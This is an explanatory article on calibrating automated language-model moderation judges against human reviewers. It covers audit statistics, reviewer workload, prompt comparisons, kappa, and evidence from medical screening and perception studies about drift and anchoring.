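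Suppose a forum reviewer overrules the judge and writes, "She asked about glazes, not courses, so this link isn't allowed." MemAlign might turn this comment into the guideline that a question about technique is not a request for a course. It would also keep the post as an example for similar cases.

The comment has to explain the label rather than the final decision. Otherwise, a comment about the potter's kiln fire might become a guideline that permits advertisements from anyone in difficulty.

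*GEPA* (2025) describes a method that changes only the instructions. The software runs the existing prompt on a small batch of cases and collects the results with written feedback, which can include people's explanations. A language model reads these and proposes new instructions. The software then scores the candidates and develops the promising ones further.

The table doesn't show that MemAlign is better than GEPA in general. Tan and colleagues gave GEPA a small budget of 40 scoring calls, and the better version of MemAlign differed between the two groups. With only 30 messages, such differences may be due to chance. The team also picked the winning methods using the scores it reports, so those scores are probably a little too high. According to Databricks' *Align LLM judges with human feedback*, 10 labelled cases can be enough for reasonable results, but 50 to 100 work better. These numbers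 may be enough to start with, but they are too small to measure rare errors.

The fitted judges also lost some of the disagreement they were meant to preserve. Peer supporters barely agreed beyond chance on whether a reply should give advice (0.07), while the judges fitted to them agreed much more (0.43). The supporters labelled 30 messages and the judges labelled more than 10,000, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But a platform shouldn't treat agreement between judges fitted this way as evidence that its reviewers agree.

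### How tuning on escalated cases can backfire

A moderation team usually tunes its judge on escalated cases, because those are the ones its reviewers have decided. In the earlier queue of 10,000 cases, the judge escalates 500. Suppose the team rewrites the prompt, and the judge's agreement with reviewers on the escalated cases rises from 70% to 85%, but its error rate on the 9,500 cases it decides alone rises from 2% to 3%.

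| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 500 escalated cases | 150 | 75 |
| Errors among the 9,500 other cases | 190 | 285 |
| All the judge's errors | 340 | 360 |
| Errors that reach users | 190 | 285 |

Reviewers would have corrected the errors on escalated cases anyway. The change therefore improves the judge where its mistakes do little harm, and users receive 95 more wrong decisions a week. Testing the judge on held-out escalated cases would not reveal the problem, because the judge has improved on those cases.

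The random audit might not reveal it either. A sample of 300 from the 9,500 cases should contain about 6 errors before the change and 9 after it, and chance alone often produces a difference of 3. A standard statistical test would detect the increase only about 12% of the time.

To have an 80% chance of detecting it, at the usual 5% significance level, the team would need about this many cases in each period:

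n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800

Few organisations could pay reviewers to check 40% of the cases the judge decides alone, both before and after every change of prompt.

### Comparing two versions on the same cases

The team can save reviewers' time by running the old and new versions on the same cases and having reviewers decide only those on which the verdicts differ. Suppose that, on the 9,500 cases, the new version corrects 60 of the old version's errors and makes 155 new ones. This gives the same rise in errors, from 190 to 285, and the verdicts differ on 215 cases. If the only possible verdicts are "violation" and "acceptable", exactly one version is right on each of these cases.

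Reviewers who decided all 215 cases correctly would find the full difference of 95 errors. Even a random 100 of the 215 would be enough to reject the new prompt. The old version would be right in about 72 of them and the new one in 28, far from the even split expected if the versions were equally good. With these 100 reviews, instead of about 7,600, the team could estimate that the new prompt adds between 57 and 132 errors.

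The reviewers should not see either version's verdict. The team should also run the old version twice, because language models can give different answers to the same case, and this may explain some of the 215 differences. The team needs to check which cases the new version would escalate, since its confidence may have changed.

The comparison measures only the effect of changing the judge. It misses the 130 cases in which both versions give the same wrong verdict, so the team still needs the random audit.

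Li and colleagues used a similar design to compare JEV with GPT-6 Astra. People examined all 108 test items on which only one of the two judges matched the existing label, all 55 on which neither did, and, as a check on cases that looked settled, 20 on which both did. On JudgeBench, one of the three tests, the people sided with GPT-6 Astra on 57 of the 69 items where the judges disagreed, and with JEV on one.

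An experiment can't show that a revision is an improvement without the old version's results. *U4RASD at KnowledgeGraphEval-2026* (2026) used GEPA to revise a prompt for identifying relationships described in Arabic texts. The best new prompt was right on 54% of 196 validation examples. Nobody had recorded the old prompt's score on those examples, so the paper claims no improvement and its official system didn't adopt the new prompt.

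### When labels from ambiguous cases spread

Reviewers see only a small share of the cases, so any change to the judge extends their decisions to many cases they haven't seen. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how badly this can go. The study covered 16,384 features, which are patterns of activity inside a language model, and explanations of those features written by other models. Three experts sorted features into five categories, such as "well explained" or "noisy". Each expert assigned final categories to between 85 and 106 features by hand, and a small classifier used that expert's labels to categorize the remaining features.

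Kim and colleagues scored both kinds of label against a reference set of 233 features. The experts' own labels had an F1 of 0.60 to 0.65, averaged over the five categories, while the labels that the classifiers extended from them scored only 0.23 to 0.29. Kim and colleagues suggest that this was partly because of how the software chose features for the experts to label. It began with typical features, then moved to those that were hardest to classify, so each classifier learned how one expert settled a few ambiguous features and applied that everywhere.

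The design doesn't prove that explanation. The reference set consisted of features that at least one expert had labelled by hand, so it too contained many ambiguous ones, and the classifier may have done better on the rest. The study also didn't compare the classifier with one trained on randomly chosen features. Two of the five categories had only 16 and 11 features in the reference set, yet each counted for a fifth of the score. One author set the reference labels after reading a language model's reasons for its own labels, which may have pulled the author's labels toward the model's.

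The classifier also worked from at most 11 numerical measurements, whereas a language-model judge can read a case and a written policy, so the figures are weak evidence of how far such a judge would go wrong. They do fit Vinjumur's finding that randomly chosen emails made better training examples than disputed ones, and Vinjumur did compare the two kinds of example.

Kim and colleagues recommend settling the boundaries between categories before extending labels automatically, and keeping a shared list of reference examples. As a further safeguard, one of their experts proposed showing people a random sample of the labels the classifier had assigned with high confidence. Similarly, before a new prompt takes effect, a forum could have reviewers blindly decide a random sample of the posts that the judge would decide alone under that prompt.

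## Planning the reviewers' workload

Blind samples, second readings and comparisons of prompts all take reviewers' time. An automated judge that handles 95% of cases saves less than 95% of their hours, because the cases it leaves to people take longer and checking the judge is new work.

### From 333 hours to 80

Take the queue of 10,000 cases a week again, with invented times. If people decided every case at an average of 2 minutes, they would need 333 hours. With the judge in place, the weekly work might look like this:

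| Work | Cases | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding escalated cases | 500 | 6 | 50 |
| Blind audits of cases the judge decided alone | 300 | 3 | 15 |
| Second readings of escalated cases | 100 | 6 | 10 |
| One-hour meeting of five reviewers | – | – | 5 |
| Total | | | 80 |

The number of cases people decide falls by 95%, but their hours fall by only 76%. About half of that gap exists because the escalated cases are harder. At 6 minutes each, those 500 cases took 50 of the original 333 hours, or 15%, so removing all the others saves 85%. Calibration adds 30 hours, which reduces the saving by another 9 percentage points.

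With these times, the judge would save nothing once it escalated about 3,000 of the 10,000 cases. The real limit would be somewhat higher because the extra escalations would include easier cases. Some systems send people a much larger share. In *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026), a language-model audit produced 35,998 records of possible problems and sent 21,452 of them (59.6%) to human case review.

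An organisation should measure its own review times before planning around them. GPT-4's suggestions didn't save annotators time in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, and an automated judge's findings may even slow reviewers down. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) studied reviewers of AI-generated video advertisements at the company Anoki. A review took a median of 4.1 minutes with the judges' findings on screen and 2.9 minutes without them.

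Medical researchers have measured how much longer the remaining cases take. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied German radiologists who could use software that tagged unsuspicious mammograms as normal. The radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a mammogram tagged normal and 67 seconds on any other. The software tagged 59% of examinations in the AI group as normal, but skipping those would have cut reading time by only about 46%. The radiologists could see the tag, however, which may have made them read those mammograms faster.

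### Triage in breast screening

The strongest controlled evidence on triage and workload comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard breast cancer screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that the software gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas.

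Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues report that radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the group without AI, a reduction of 44.2%. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, give the final results on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore didn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers, but it ruled out a 20% increase, the limit the researchers had set. Screening with AI support caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

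MASAI's radiologists did not also calibrate the system, so the 44% leaves out the kind of work that takes 30 hours in the example. The figure also measures readings rather than hours, and the second readings the trial dropped were mostly of low-risk mammograms, which are probably the quickest to read. Finally, a radiologist still read every mammogram, whereas a moderation judge may decide most cases alone.

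Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged normal. Cancer detection would have been 16.7% higher than in the group without AI, compared with 17.6% when radiologists read everything. But the 20 cancers that radiologists found among the 154,891 normal-tagged examinations in the AI group would have been missed.

How much work AI saves depends heavily on how a screening programme uses it. In the British GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, using AI for an additional reading raised the workload by 6%, while using it for triage cut the workload by up to 44% in a simulation. Roy, Sossavi and Molière conclude in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* that triage consistently halves radiologists' workload, but that replacing the second radiologist with AI may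 just move work to the meetings that settle disagreements.

Even a large cut in readings may free little of a radiologist's week. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) estimated in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* that reading screening mammograms takes only 9% of radiologists' working time at Norway's breast centres. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would therefore free about 4.5%, or the work of 3.3 full-time radiologists nationally. If the share of women called back for further tests rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra examinations would take the time of 4.6 radiologists, which is more than the saving. Hovda and colleagues also point out that local validation and continuing quality checks often need radiologists.

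Appeals could have a similar effect in moderation. If users appealed against 100 of the judge's decisions a week and each appeal took 6 minutes to review, reviewers would need another 10 hours a week.

### How urgent cases crowd out calibration

When the team falls behind, it will probably postpone the audit first, because an audit has no deadline and nobody is waiting for it. If the team postpones cases instead, users whose posts the forum has hidden will complain, and a manager can see how many cases are overdue.

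The UK's asylum system, where people decide cases without an automated judge, also sacrificed quality checks for output. *An inspection of asylum casework June to October 2023*, by the country's immigration inspector (ICIBI), criticised the effort to clear a backlog "at all costs" and said routine quality assurance on interviews and decisions had been "sacrificed for increased productivity". Withdrawn claims made up 22% of all decisions since June 2022, and only one of those withdrawals had gone through formal quality assurance. According to EIN, an immigration law information service, a later inspection covering June to December 2025 found that decision quality had fallen to an "unacceptable level" and that the focus on productivity had contributed.

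The damage may be harder to see with an automated judge. Suppose the forum stops its audits when the judge is wrong in 2% of the 9,500 cases it decides alone each week. Spammers learn to write more like helpful members, and the error rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point every week. After 12 weeks it is 3.2%, and the judge has made about 740 more wrong decisions than it would have at 2%. The last measured error rate is still 2%, and the reviewers' queue may look the same because the judge is confident about the new spam and doesn't send it to them.

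### When a model update doubles the queue

Now suppose the supplier updates the model behind the judge, and escalations rise from 500 to 1,000 a week. Deciding them takes 100 hours, so the whole plan needs 130, but the team still has 80. It can use those hours in several ways:

| Rule | Escalated cases decided | Escalated cases left waiting | Calibration hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide escalated cases first | 800 | 200 | 0 |
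| Protect all calibration | 500 | 500 | 30 |
| Halve calibration | 650 | 350 | 15 |
| Protect calibration and cap escalations at 500 | 500 | 0, but the judge decides 500 more cases | 30 |

The first rule gets the most cases decided, but the backlog still grows by 200 cases each week, so the team has no time for calibration in the following weeks either. The team also stops checking the judge just after the judge has changed. The new version may only report lower confidence, or it may also make more mistakes in the cases it decides alone, and the team can't tell which from the escalated cases.

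If the old version is still available, going back to it is probably the best first step. The forum can then compare the two versions on the same cases before it tries the new one again. If the supplier has withdrawn the old version, the forum has to find more reviewer hours or choose which work to leave undone.

Reserving hours for calibration keeps it from being the automatic thing to cut when reviewers are busy. The team could start each day with an hour of blind audits, or mix audit cases into the ordinary queue so that both kinds wait equally long. In a busy week, it can shrink the audit instead of cancelling it. Auditing 100 cases takes 5 hours and gives a less precise estimate than a larger audit, but it can still reveal a large rise in errors. The team should choose the 100 cases at random, since reviewers in a hurry might otherwise pick the shortest.

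Short sessions may also make the audits more reliable. A tired auditor who overlooks violations will agree with a judge that missed them, which makes the judge look better than it is. In the study of video advertisements, one reviewer checked 60 advertisements with the judges' findings hidden. The reviewer's median time fell from 4.4 minutes on the first 20 to 1.5 on the last 20, and the share of scenes marked as showing the product wrongly fell from 25% to 12%. That share had not fallen in this way when the same reviewer checked the same advertisements with the findings on screen. Agarwaal and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and it covers only one reviewer, who had seen the advertisements two weeks earlier.

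A cap limits how many cases the judge can send to people. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes the workload saving as something the operator sets by choosing the triage threshold. An organisation can likewise choose a threshold that fits the reviewer hours it has.

The cases above the cap still need a decision. If the judge is wrong in a fifth of the 500 extra cases, 100 people receive a wrong decision that a reviewer might have corrected. The forum should therefore rank escalated cases by the harm a mistake would cause rather than by order of arrival, and give users a way to reach a person. It should also audit the cases above the cap as a separate group. Reserved hours and caps follow from this arithmetic, but no trial described here has tested them.

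### Fewer false alarms at MagicSchool

An organisation can also free reviewers' hours by reducing its judge's false alarms. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, which provides AI tools to millions of teachers, revised 21 judges. Each judge checks the tools' answers for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis, praising work excessively or breaking off mid-sentence, and returns "pass" or "fail" with a reason. Analysts read the fails and decide whether to change the product. A separate system moderates students' conversations in real time.

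Over six months, about 140,000 of 2.5 million evaluations returned a fail, and a second model did not confirm 94% of those. When a supplier upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy judge, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. Staff had to investigate to establish that the judge had changed and the product hadn't.

The team made three kinds of change:

1. It ran many of the judges several times on the same answer, up to a maximum of five. An answer entered the analysts' main queue only if every run failed it. The software stopped at the first pass, which kept costs low, and recorded split verdicts at a lower priority.
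2. It chose a model for each judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on many questions of tone and teaching, and GPT-5.4 on structural and mathematical checks. One cheaper judge used Claude Haiku 4.5.
3. It softened many of the rules. Ten judges now fail an answer only if the violation is unambiguous, and six only if the fault dominates the answer. Eleven consider the answer as a whole instead of failing it over one item on a checklist. The old rule on excessive praise, for example, could fail an answer for containing three encouraging phrases, even if it also corrected the student's work.

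Failing an answer only when every repeated run fails it reduces false alarms but misses more violations. Suppose a judge wrongly fails a particular kind of acceptable answer 20% of the time and correctly fails a particular kind of violation 95% of the time. If three runs were independent, all three would fail the acceptable answer 0.8% of the time and the violation 86% of the time. Runs of the same model tend to repeat their mistakes, so both effects are usually smaller.

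The team tested the judges on 2,482 invented cases designed to be difficult. Before the changes, the judges raised 4,002 flags on these cases, of which 24 were right, a precision of 0.6%. Afterwards they raised 88 flags, of which 43 were right, or 48.9%. To find one real failure, an analyst would have had to read about 167 flags before the changes and about two afterwards.

The team built a second set of 570 invented cases to check that the more lenient judges still caught the worst failures. A person confirmed that each case contained an unmistakable violation of one judge's rule. Staff wrote the cases about self-harm, abuse and domestic violence by hand, with help from an open model, because commercial models refused to produce realistic ones. The four judges in the most serious category had to catch all of their severe cases before the team would accept a new version.

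Before the changes, individual judges caught between 73% and 100% of their cases. Afterward, all 21 judges caught all of their cases. The improvement came from more than softening, because the team also added stricter wording on priority failures to nine judges.

The two precision figures are not strictly comparable. The team checked all 88 later flags by hand, but it dismissed some of the 4,002 earlier ones using fixed rules. Even if those rules had wrongly dismissed 100 real failures, the earlier precision would have been only about 3%. More seriously, the team chose its settings on the same 2,482 cases it used to report the result, so the judges may do worse on new material. The team also didn't test each change separately, and it left out five other judges whose false alarms it couldn't reduce enough.

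Rohlfs and colleagues warn that their handling of split verdicts would not suit front-line moderation. At MagicSchool, a missed flag may lead analysts to overlook a fault in the product. On a forum, the same rule could leave a threat in place because one of three runs passed it. A forum could instead escalate cases with split verdicts, though that would add to the reviewers' hours.

### What a synthetic test set can show

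The team can test the judge on the 570 severe cases after every change, without waiting for a real student in crisis. A judge that misses one clearly needs attention. Once people have checked the cases, each run takes almost none of their time, so such a set is useful in weeks when the audit has shrunk.

A set of invented cases can't show what share of real violations the judge catches. The MagicSchool team dropped borderline cases from its set, and some of the models that invented cases also served as judges, so they may have found those cases unusually easy. A craft forum's judge might catch 50 invented advertisements that say "Buy my course now!" but pass a potter's post that says, "I go into this more in week three of my class." A team also can't invent examples of a kind of violation it hasn't thought of.

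Small samples add further uncertainty. One of MagicSchool's judges had only 12 severe cases, and catching all 12 could still mean a true detection rate as low as 73.5%. With 79 cases, the most any judge had, the lower limit is 95.4%. Both limits apply only to violations like the ones the team invented.

A synthetic set also overstates a judge's precision if violations are more common in it than in real use. If a judge catches every violation and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers, 99% of its flags are correct when half the answers are violations, but only 9% are correct when one in 1,000 is. An organisation therefore still needs random audits. When an audit finds a serious violation that the judge missed, the team can add similar cases to the synthetic set.

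### Strain and loss of practice

Automated triage can make an hour of reviewing more distressing even if people see fewer distressing posts in total. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 weekly posts are graphic. Ten people who divide all the posts among themselves each see about 10 graphic ones in a 33-hour week. If the automated judge escalates 60 of the graphic posts to a team of five, each reviewer sees 12 in a 16-hour week. A judge could also make reviewing less distressing by reliably removing the plainest cases of gore before people see them.

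Moderators who view streams of traumatic material have reported anxiety, depression and symptoms of post-traumatic stress, including intrusive memories, according to Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*. *When Testing AI Tests Us* raises the same concern about people who provoke AI systems into producing harmful material and document the results.

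It's much less clear how triage itself affects reviewers. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, for example, surveyed 160 moderators at one company. Such a survey can measure distress among people who already do the work, but it can't show what changed when software took away the easy cases. Until someone studies that directly, an organisation should track how many distressing cases each reviewer sees per hour, since the team's total may fall while individual exposure rises.

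Reviewers may also lose skills when they no longer handle routine cases. The closest evidence is mixed and comes from colonoscopy, where software highlights possible growths during the examination. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites a study of examinations that doctors performed without AI. They found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over the same period could explain the fall, and Sánchez treats it as a signal rather than proof.

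A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used the software. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before using it and in 27.2% after they stopped. Among inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they used the software and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, their rates before and after using the software did not differ significantly, so they showed no clear lasting gain in skill. The trial could have missed a modest effect because it included so few doctors, and three of the inexperienced ones performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

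In both studies, the doctors still performed every examination, but a moderator whose judge handles the ordinary posts stops deciding them. This might harm her skills more, especially if she is new and has never learned what an ordinary post looks like. The blind audits may help. They make up 300 of the 800 cases that reviewers decide for the first time each week, and most are routine, so sharing them among all reviewers gives everyone some practice and some relief from the hardest material.

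## Keeping reviewers consistent

When an organisation measures its judge against reviewers' labels, a change in the reviewers can look like a change in the judge. If the forum's reviewers become stricter about advertisements in March, the judge will seem to miss more spam from then on, even though its verdicts have not changed.

### Measuring consistency

To check whether reviewers agree, the forum has two of them decide the same posts blind. It then calculates their rate of agreement and Cohen's kappa (or Fleiss' kappa if three or more people decided each post). The 100 second readings in the weekly plan provide some of this data, but they cover only escalated posts, so the forum should also have some ordinary posts read twice.

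The forum puts posts a reviewer decided in the spring back into her queue, without telling her, to check whether she still applies the same standard. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, a practical guide for software teams, recommends a similar check for teams with only one expert, who relabels a random 10% of the cases blind a week later. A gap of several months is better for detecting a slow shift, and the reviewer is less likely to remember the posts. She must see the same text under the same version of the policy, because a different answer under a new rule may be correct.

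Some changed answers are slips or close calls. If a reviewer changes 10 answers and becomes stricter in 5 and more lenient in 5, she is probably a little erratic. If she becomes stricter in 9 of the 10, her standard has probably moved, since chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time.

If five reviewers each repeated ten of their old posts a week, at 3 minutes per post, the repeats would take two and a half hours a week in total. One week's repeats are too few to assess anyone. Even after five weeks, a reviewer who matched her old answers on 45 of 50 posts could have a true consistency rate anywhere from 78% to 97%.

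The best way to measure agreement between reviewers and the judge is to use reviewers' blind answers on the random audit sample. If agreement changes, the forum can run a saved version of the judge on the same posts to see whether the judge caused the change.

Reviewers can be consistent and still be wrong. A reviewer who approves every post is perfectly consistent, and a whole team can misread a rule in the same way. To check correctness, the forum needs labels from people with authority over the rule, such as a golden set from the policy team.

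### Why kappa changes when the queue changes

Suppose two reviewers decide 1,000 posts and agree on 95% of them. Their kappa depends heavily on how many of the posts are violations. The table assumes that both reviewers flag the same number of posts.

| | Half are violations | 5% are violations |
|---|---|---|
| Posts each reviewer flags | 500 | 50 |
| Posts both flag | 475 | 25 |
| Posts only one flags | 50 | 50 |
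| Posts neither flags | 475 | 925 |
| Agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.90 | 0.47 |

In the second column, chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.47. The low kappa reflects a real problem, because when one reviewer flags a post, the other flags it only half the time. But it doesn't mean the reviewers have become less careful.

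A change in escalation rules could produce this drop. Perhaps the forum used to escalate posts that the judge flagged as probable spam, and half of them were spam. Then it started escalating every post from a new account, and only 5% of those were spam. The reviewers would still disagree on one post in 20, but their kappa would fall from 0.90 to 0.47.

Chrome for Developers advises teams to aim for a kappa of at least 0.61 and treats anything lower as a sign that the criteria are too vague. A forum that followed this advice might rewrite a good policy because the mix of violations in its queue had changed. It can avoid this mistake by also reporting separately how often reviewers agree on violations and how often they agree on acceptable posts. Every few months, it can also give reviewers a set of old posts with the same mix of violations each time, so that a change in the queue can't affect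 the comparison.

### When people agree but the judge doesn't

An automated judge can disagree with human reviewers even when those reviewers are consistent. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, tested AI models on 91 invented requests that looked routine but contained a hidden difficulty. In one, a form asks for a film's "Initial Exhibition Date", but the film has had a festival premiere, a cinema run and an online event, and nothing on the form indicates which one counts. The model should ask for clarification instead of picking a date.

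Language-model judges rated the answers as good, partly good or failed. Three PhD researchers then rated 50 of the answers without seeing the judges' labels. The researchers' average kappa with each other was 0.95, but the judges' kappa with the researchers' majority label was only 0.71. On the 14 answers to ambiguous requests, the researchers agreed perfectly, while the judges matched them on 10 (kappa 0.55). The judges tended to accept answers that included a caveat but still took a definite position.

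With only 14 answers, a judge that matched people on 10 could have a true agreement rate anywhere from 42% to 92%. The researchers also applied detailed criteria that their own team had written, so moderators with a looser policy would probably agree less often. The audit is still a warning against letting the judge decide a type of case alone just because people easily agree on it.

When reviewers agree with each other and the judge differs from them consistently, an organisation can consider adjusting the judge's scores mathematically. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, argue that such corrections are dependable only where the human raters are stable. Three people and two judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, scored 242 spoken customer-service conversations between an AI system and shoppers or telephone customers.

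The raters agreed much more closely on some measures than on others. For one set of telephone conversations, their scores for how often customers had to repeat or correct themselves were 0.23, 0.26 and 0.24. GPT-4.1's score would have to be multiplied by 0.56, 0.62 or 0.57 to match them, so it hardly matters which rater is the standard. But when the raters counted the turns the system needed to recover from an error, their averages were 1.3, 4.9 and 2.0, and the multiplier would be about 6, 22 or 9. The raters need a clearer definition of recovery before anyone corrects GPT-4.1's scores on that measure.

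Human raters agreed fairly well on one safety measure, but the automated judges' scores were far lower. The measure was how often the system got a telephone customer's explicit confirmation before an irreversible step. The raters' scores ranged from 0.79 to 1.00, while both judges' scores were about 0.2. Singh and colleagues think this kind of gap is a good candidate for correction, but they also want people to keep checking safety.

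But they never fitted or tested any corrections, so their conclusion about when corrections work rests on argument alone. They also compared average scores instead of scores for individual conversations. Two raters who each fail 20 conversations in 100 have the same average even if they fail entirely different ones, so these figures probably overstate the raters' agreement. One rater's average scores for the shopping conversations were identical in all three test conditions, which makes them useless for checking whether that rater was stable across them.

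### How a filtered queue shifts standards

People judge a case partly by comparing it with others they have seen recently. An automated evaluator that filters the queue changes which cases reviewers see, so their standards may change too.

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, for half a second each and asked them to decide whether each was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout, while for the other, that share fell to 6% after the first 200 dots. As blue dots became rare, the second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The first group's answers hardly changed.

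The effect persisted when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become less common, when they instructed students to give the same answer if they saw a dot again, and when they offered $10 to each of the five most consistent students. The prize seems to have reduced the effect, but the instruction alone didn't.

Another of the seven studies is closer to moderation. Levari and colleagues had 84 students act as members of a research ethics board and approve or reject 240 short proposals. One ambiguous proposal was to give participants a plant, tell them it relieved itching and record their reaction when it caused itching instead. A third of the proposals were clearly unethical at first, but for one group of students the share later fell to about 4%. These students then rejected more of the ambiguous proposals than they had at the start.

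If a forum's automated judge removes obvious spam by itself, violations may become rare in the queue, and reviewers may start to treat an ordinary link to a potter's website as spam. If the judge instead passes the obviously acceptable posts and leaves a queue full of violations, reviewers may stop treating some borderline posts as violations. In a further study, students called fewer of the in-between dots blue when blue dots became more common. Roegiest and Cormack's assessors likewise called fewer documents relevant when the surrounding ones were likely to be relevant.

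The mix of cases changes in a similar way in medicine. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of decisions about skin lesions, notes that cancer may appear on only 0.5% of the images in a breast screening programme. Cancer is much more common among images that doctors refer for a closer look.

Feedback can reverse the effect of rarity on people's judgments. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), 51 people judged whether dots were blue while the share of dots from the blue end of the color range fell from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, they called more dots blue as blue became rare. When they learned after each answer whether they were right, they called fewer dots blue and so missed more of the blue ones.

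Lyu and colleagues suggest that as targets become rarer, people without feedback notice they are saying "yes" less often and compensate by saying it more. They suggest that feedback makes people more cautious about saying "yes" because it shows them that most of their mistakes are now false alarms. Moderators get most of their feedback from appeals against removals and hardly any about spam they let through. This could make them too lenient when violations are rare, though nobody in these experiments was a moderator or worked from a written policy.

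Concepts don't always widen, either. Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* cites studies in which the effect appeared in judgments of women's body size but not men's. It also cites later work by Levari in which adding more extreme examples of the rare category reduced or removed the effect. A forum could similarly mix a few blatant advertisements from its archive into a queue of doubtful posts, and use repeats to check whether reviewers' standards become steadier.

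### How reviewers drift towards the judge

Repeated exposure to the judge can change even the answers a reviewer gives before seeing its verdict, which would weaken one of the main safeguards against anchoring.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) first had 50 people look at groups of 12 faces for half a second and decide whether each group looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. They then trained a small image-recognition model on these answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new groups.

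Another 50 people first did the task alone and chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Then, in 300 further trials, they gave their own answer, saw the model's answer and could change theirs. When the model disagreed, they switched about a third of the time. More importantly, their first answers changed too, although they gave these before seeing the model's answer in each trial. They chose "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, and 61.4% in the last part of the experiment.

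The share showed no clear change among people who saw other people's answers instead, going from 50.6% to 51.5%. Part of the difference came from the model's stronger bias and part from people's view of AI. The share in the last part was 55.3% when Glickman and Sharot told participants that the model's answers came from a person, and 54.6% when they presented human answers as an AI's.

The same kind of learning can be useful. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. After working with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. With an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points, their average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two had influenced them about equally. So an organisation can't rely on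 asking reviewers whether the judge has affected them.

These were short sessions with quick visual tasks, and reviewers who have time to read a policy may be harder to influence. But reviewers see the judge's verdicts for months rather than an hour, which could make the effect larger.

Inconsistent labels may also worsen the loop. When Glickman and Sharot trained their model on accurate labels with 3% switched to "more sad", its answers had a bias of 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same slight lean, it called every group of faces sad. This suggests that a model trained on erratic reviewers' labels could exaggerate a small bias they share. A judge that follows a written prompt may not behave this way, because it doesn't learn its task only from labels.

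### Telling improvement from convergence

If a reviewer agrees with the judge more over time, she may have learned from its correct verdicts or adopted its mistakes. Blind repeats can distinguish the two if the forum also has independent labels.

Suppose a reviewer decided 200 posts in the spring and matched the judge on 160 of them. In the autumn, after months of seeing its verdicts, she decides the same posts again and matches its old verdicts on 176. Someone who has never worked with the judge labels the 40 posts on which they originally differed, and finds that the judge was right about 20 and the reviewer about the other 20. The 16 answers she changed could then be divided in very different ways:

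| | Changed answers where the judge was right | Changed answers where the judge was wrong | Net gain in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| Mere convergence | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Her agreement with the judge rises from 80% to 88% in both cases. Only the independent labels reveal whether her decisions got better.

The example assumes she repeated all her other 160 answers. In practice she will change a few of those through slips, and each change moves her away from the judge. The forum should count changes in both directions, because an erratic reviewer will also move towards the judge on some posts by chance. It can also give the same repeats to a reviewer who never sees the judge's verdicts. If that reviewer's answers shift just as much, the judge probably isn't the cause.

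### Rules, meetings and precedents

Some evidence supports agreeing on the rules before labelling. The experts who worked with Goldfarb and colleagues agreed more closely under revised guidelines. Chrome for Developers recommends that experts write the criteria together, label 30 to 50 examples with a reason for each, and revise the criteria wherever they disagree. A team that keeps revising until it agrees on the same 50 examples may only have learned those examples, so it should measure agreement again on new ones. Criteria drift also means reviewers will find some gaps in the rules only later.

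The same guide suggests saving time by having a language model write the first labels for experts to correct, but that would bring back anchoring.

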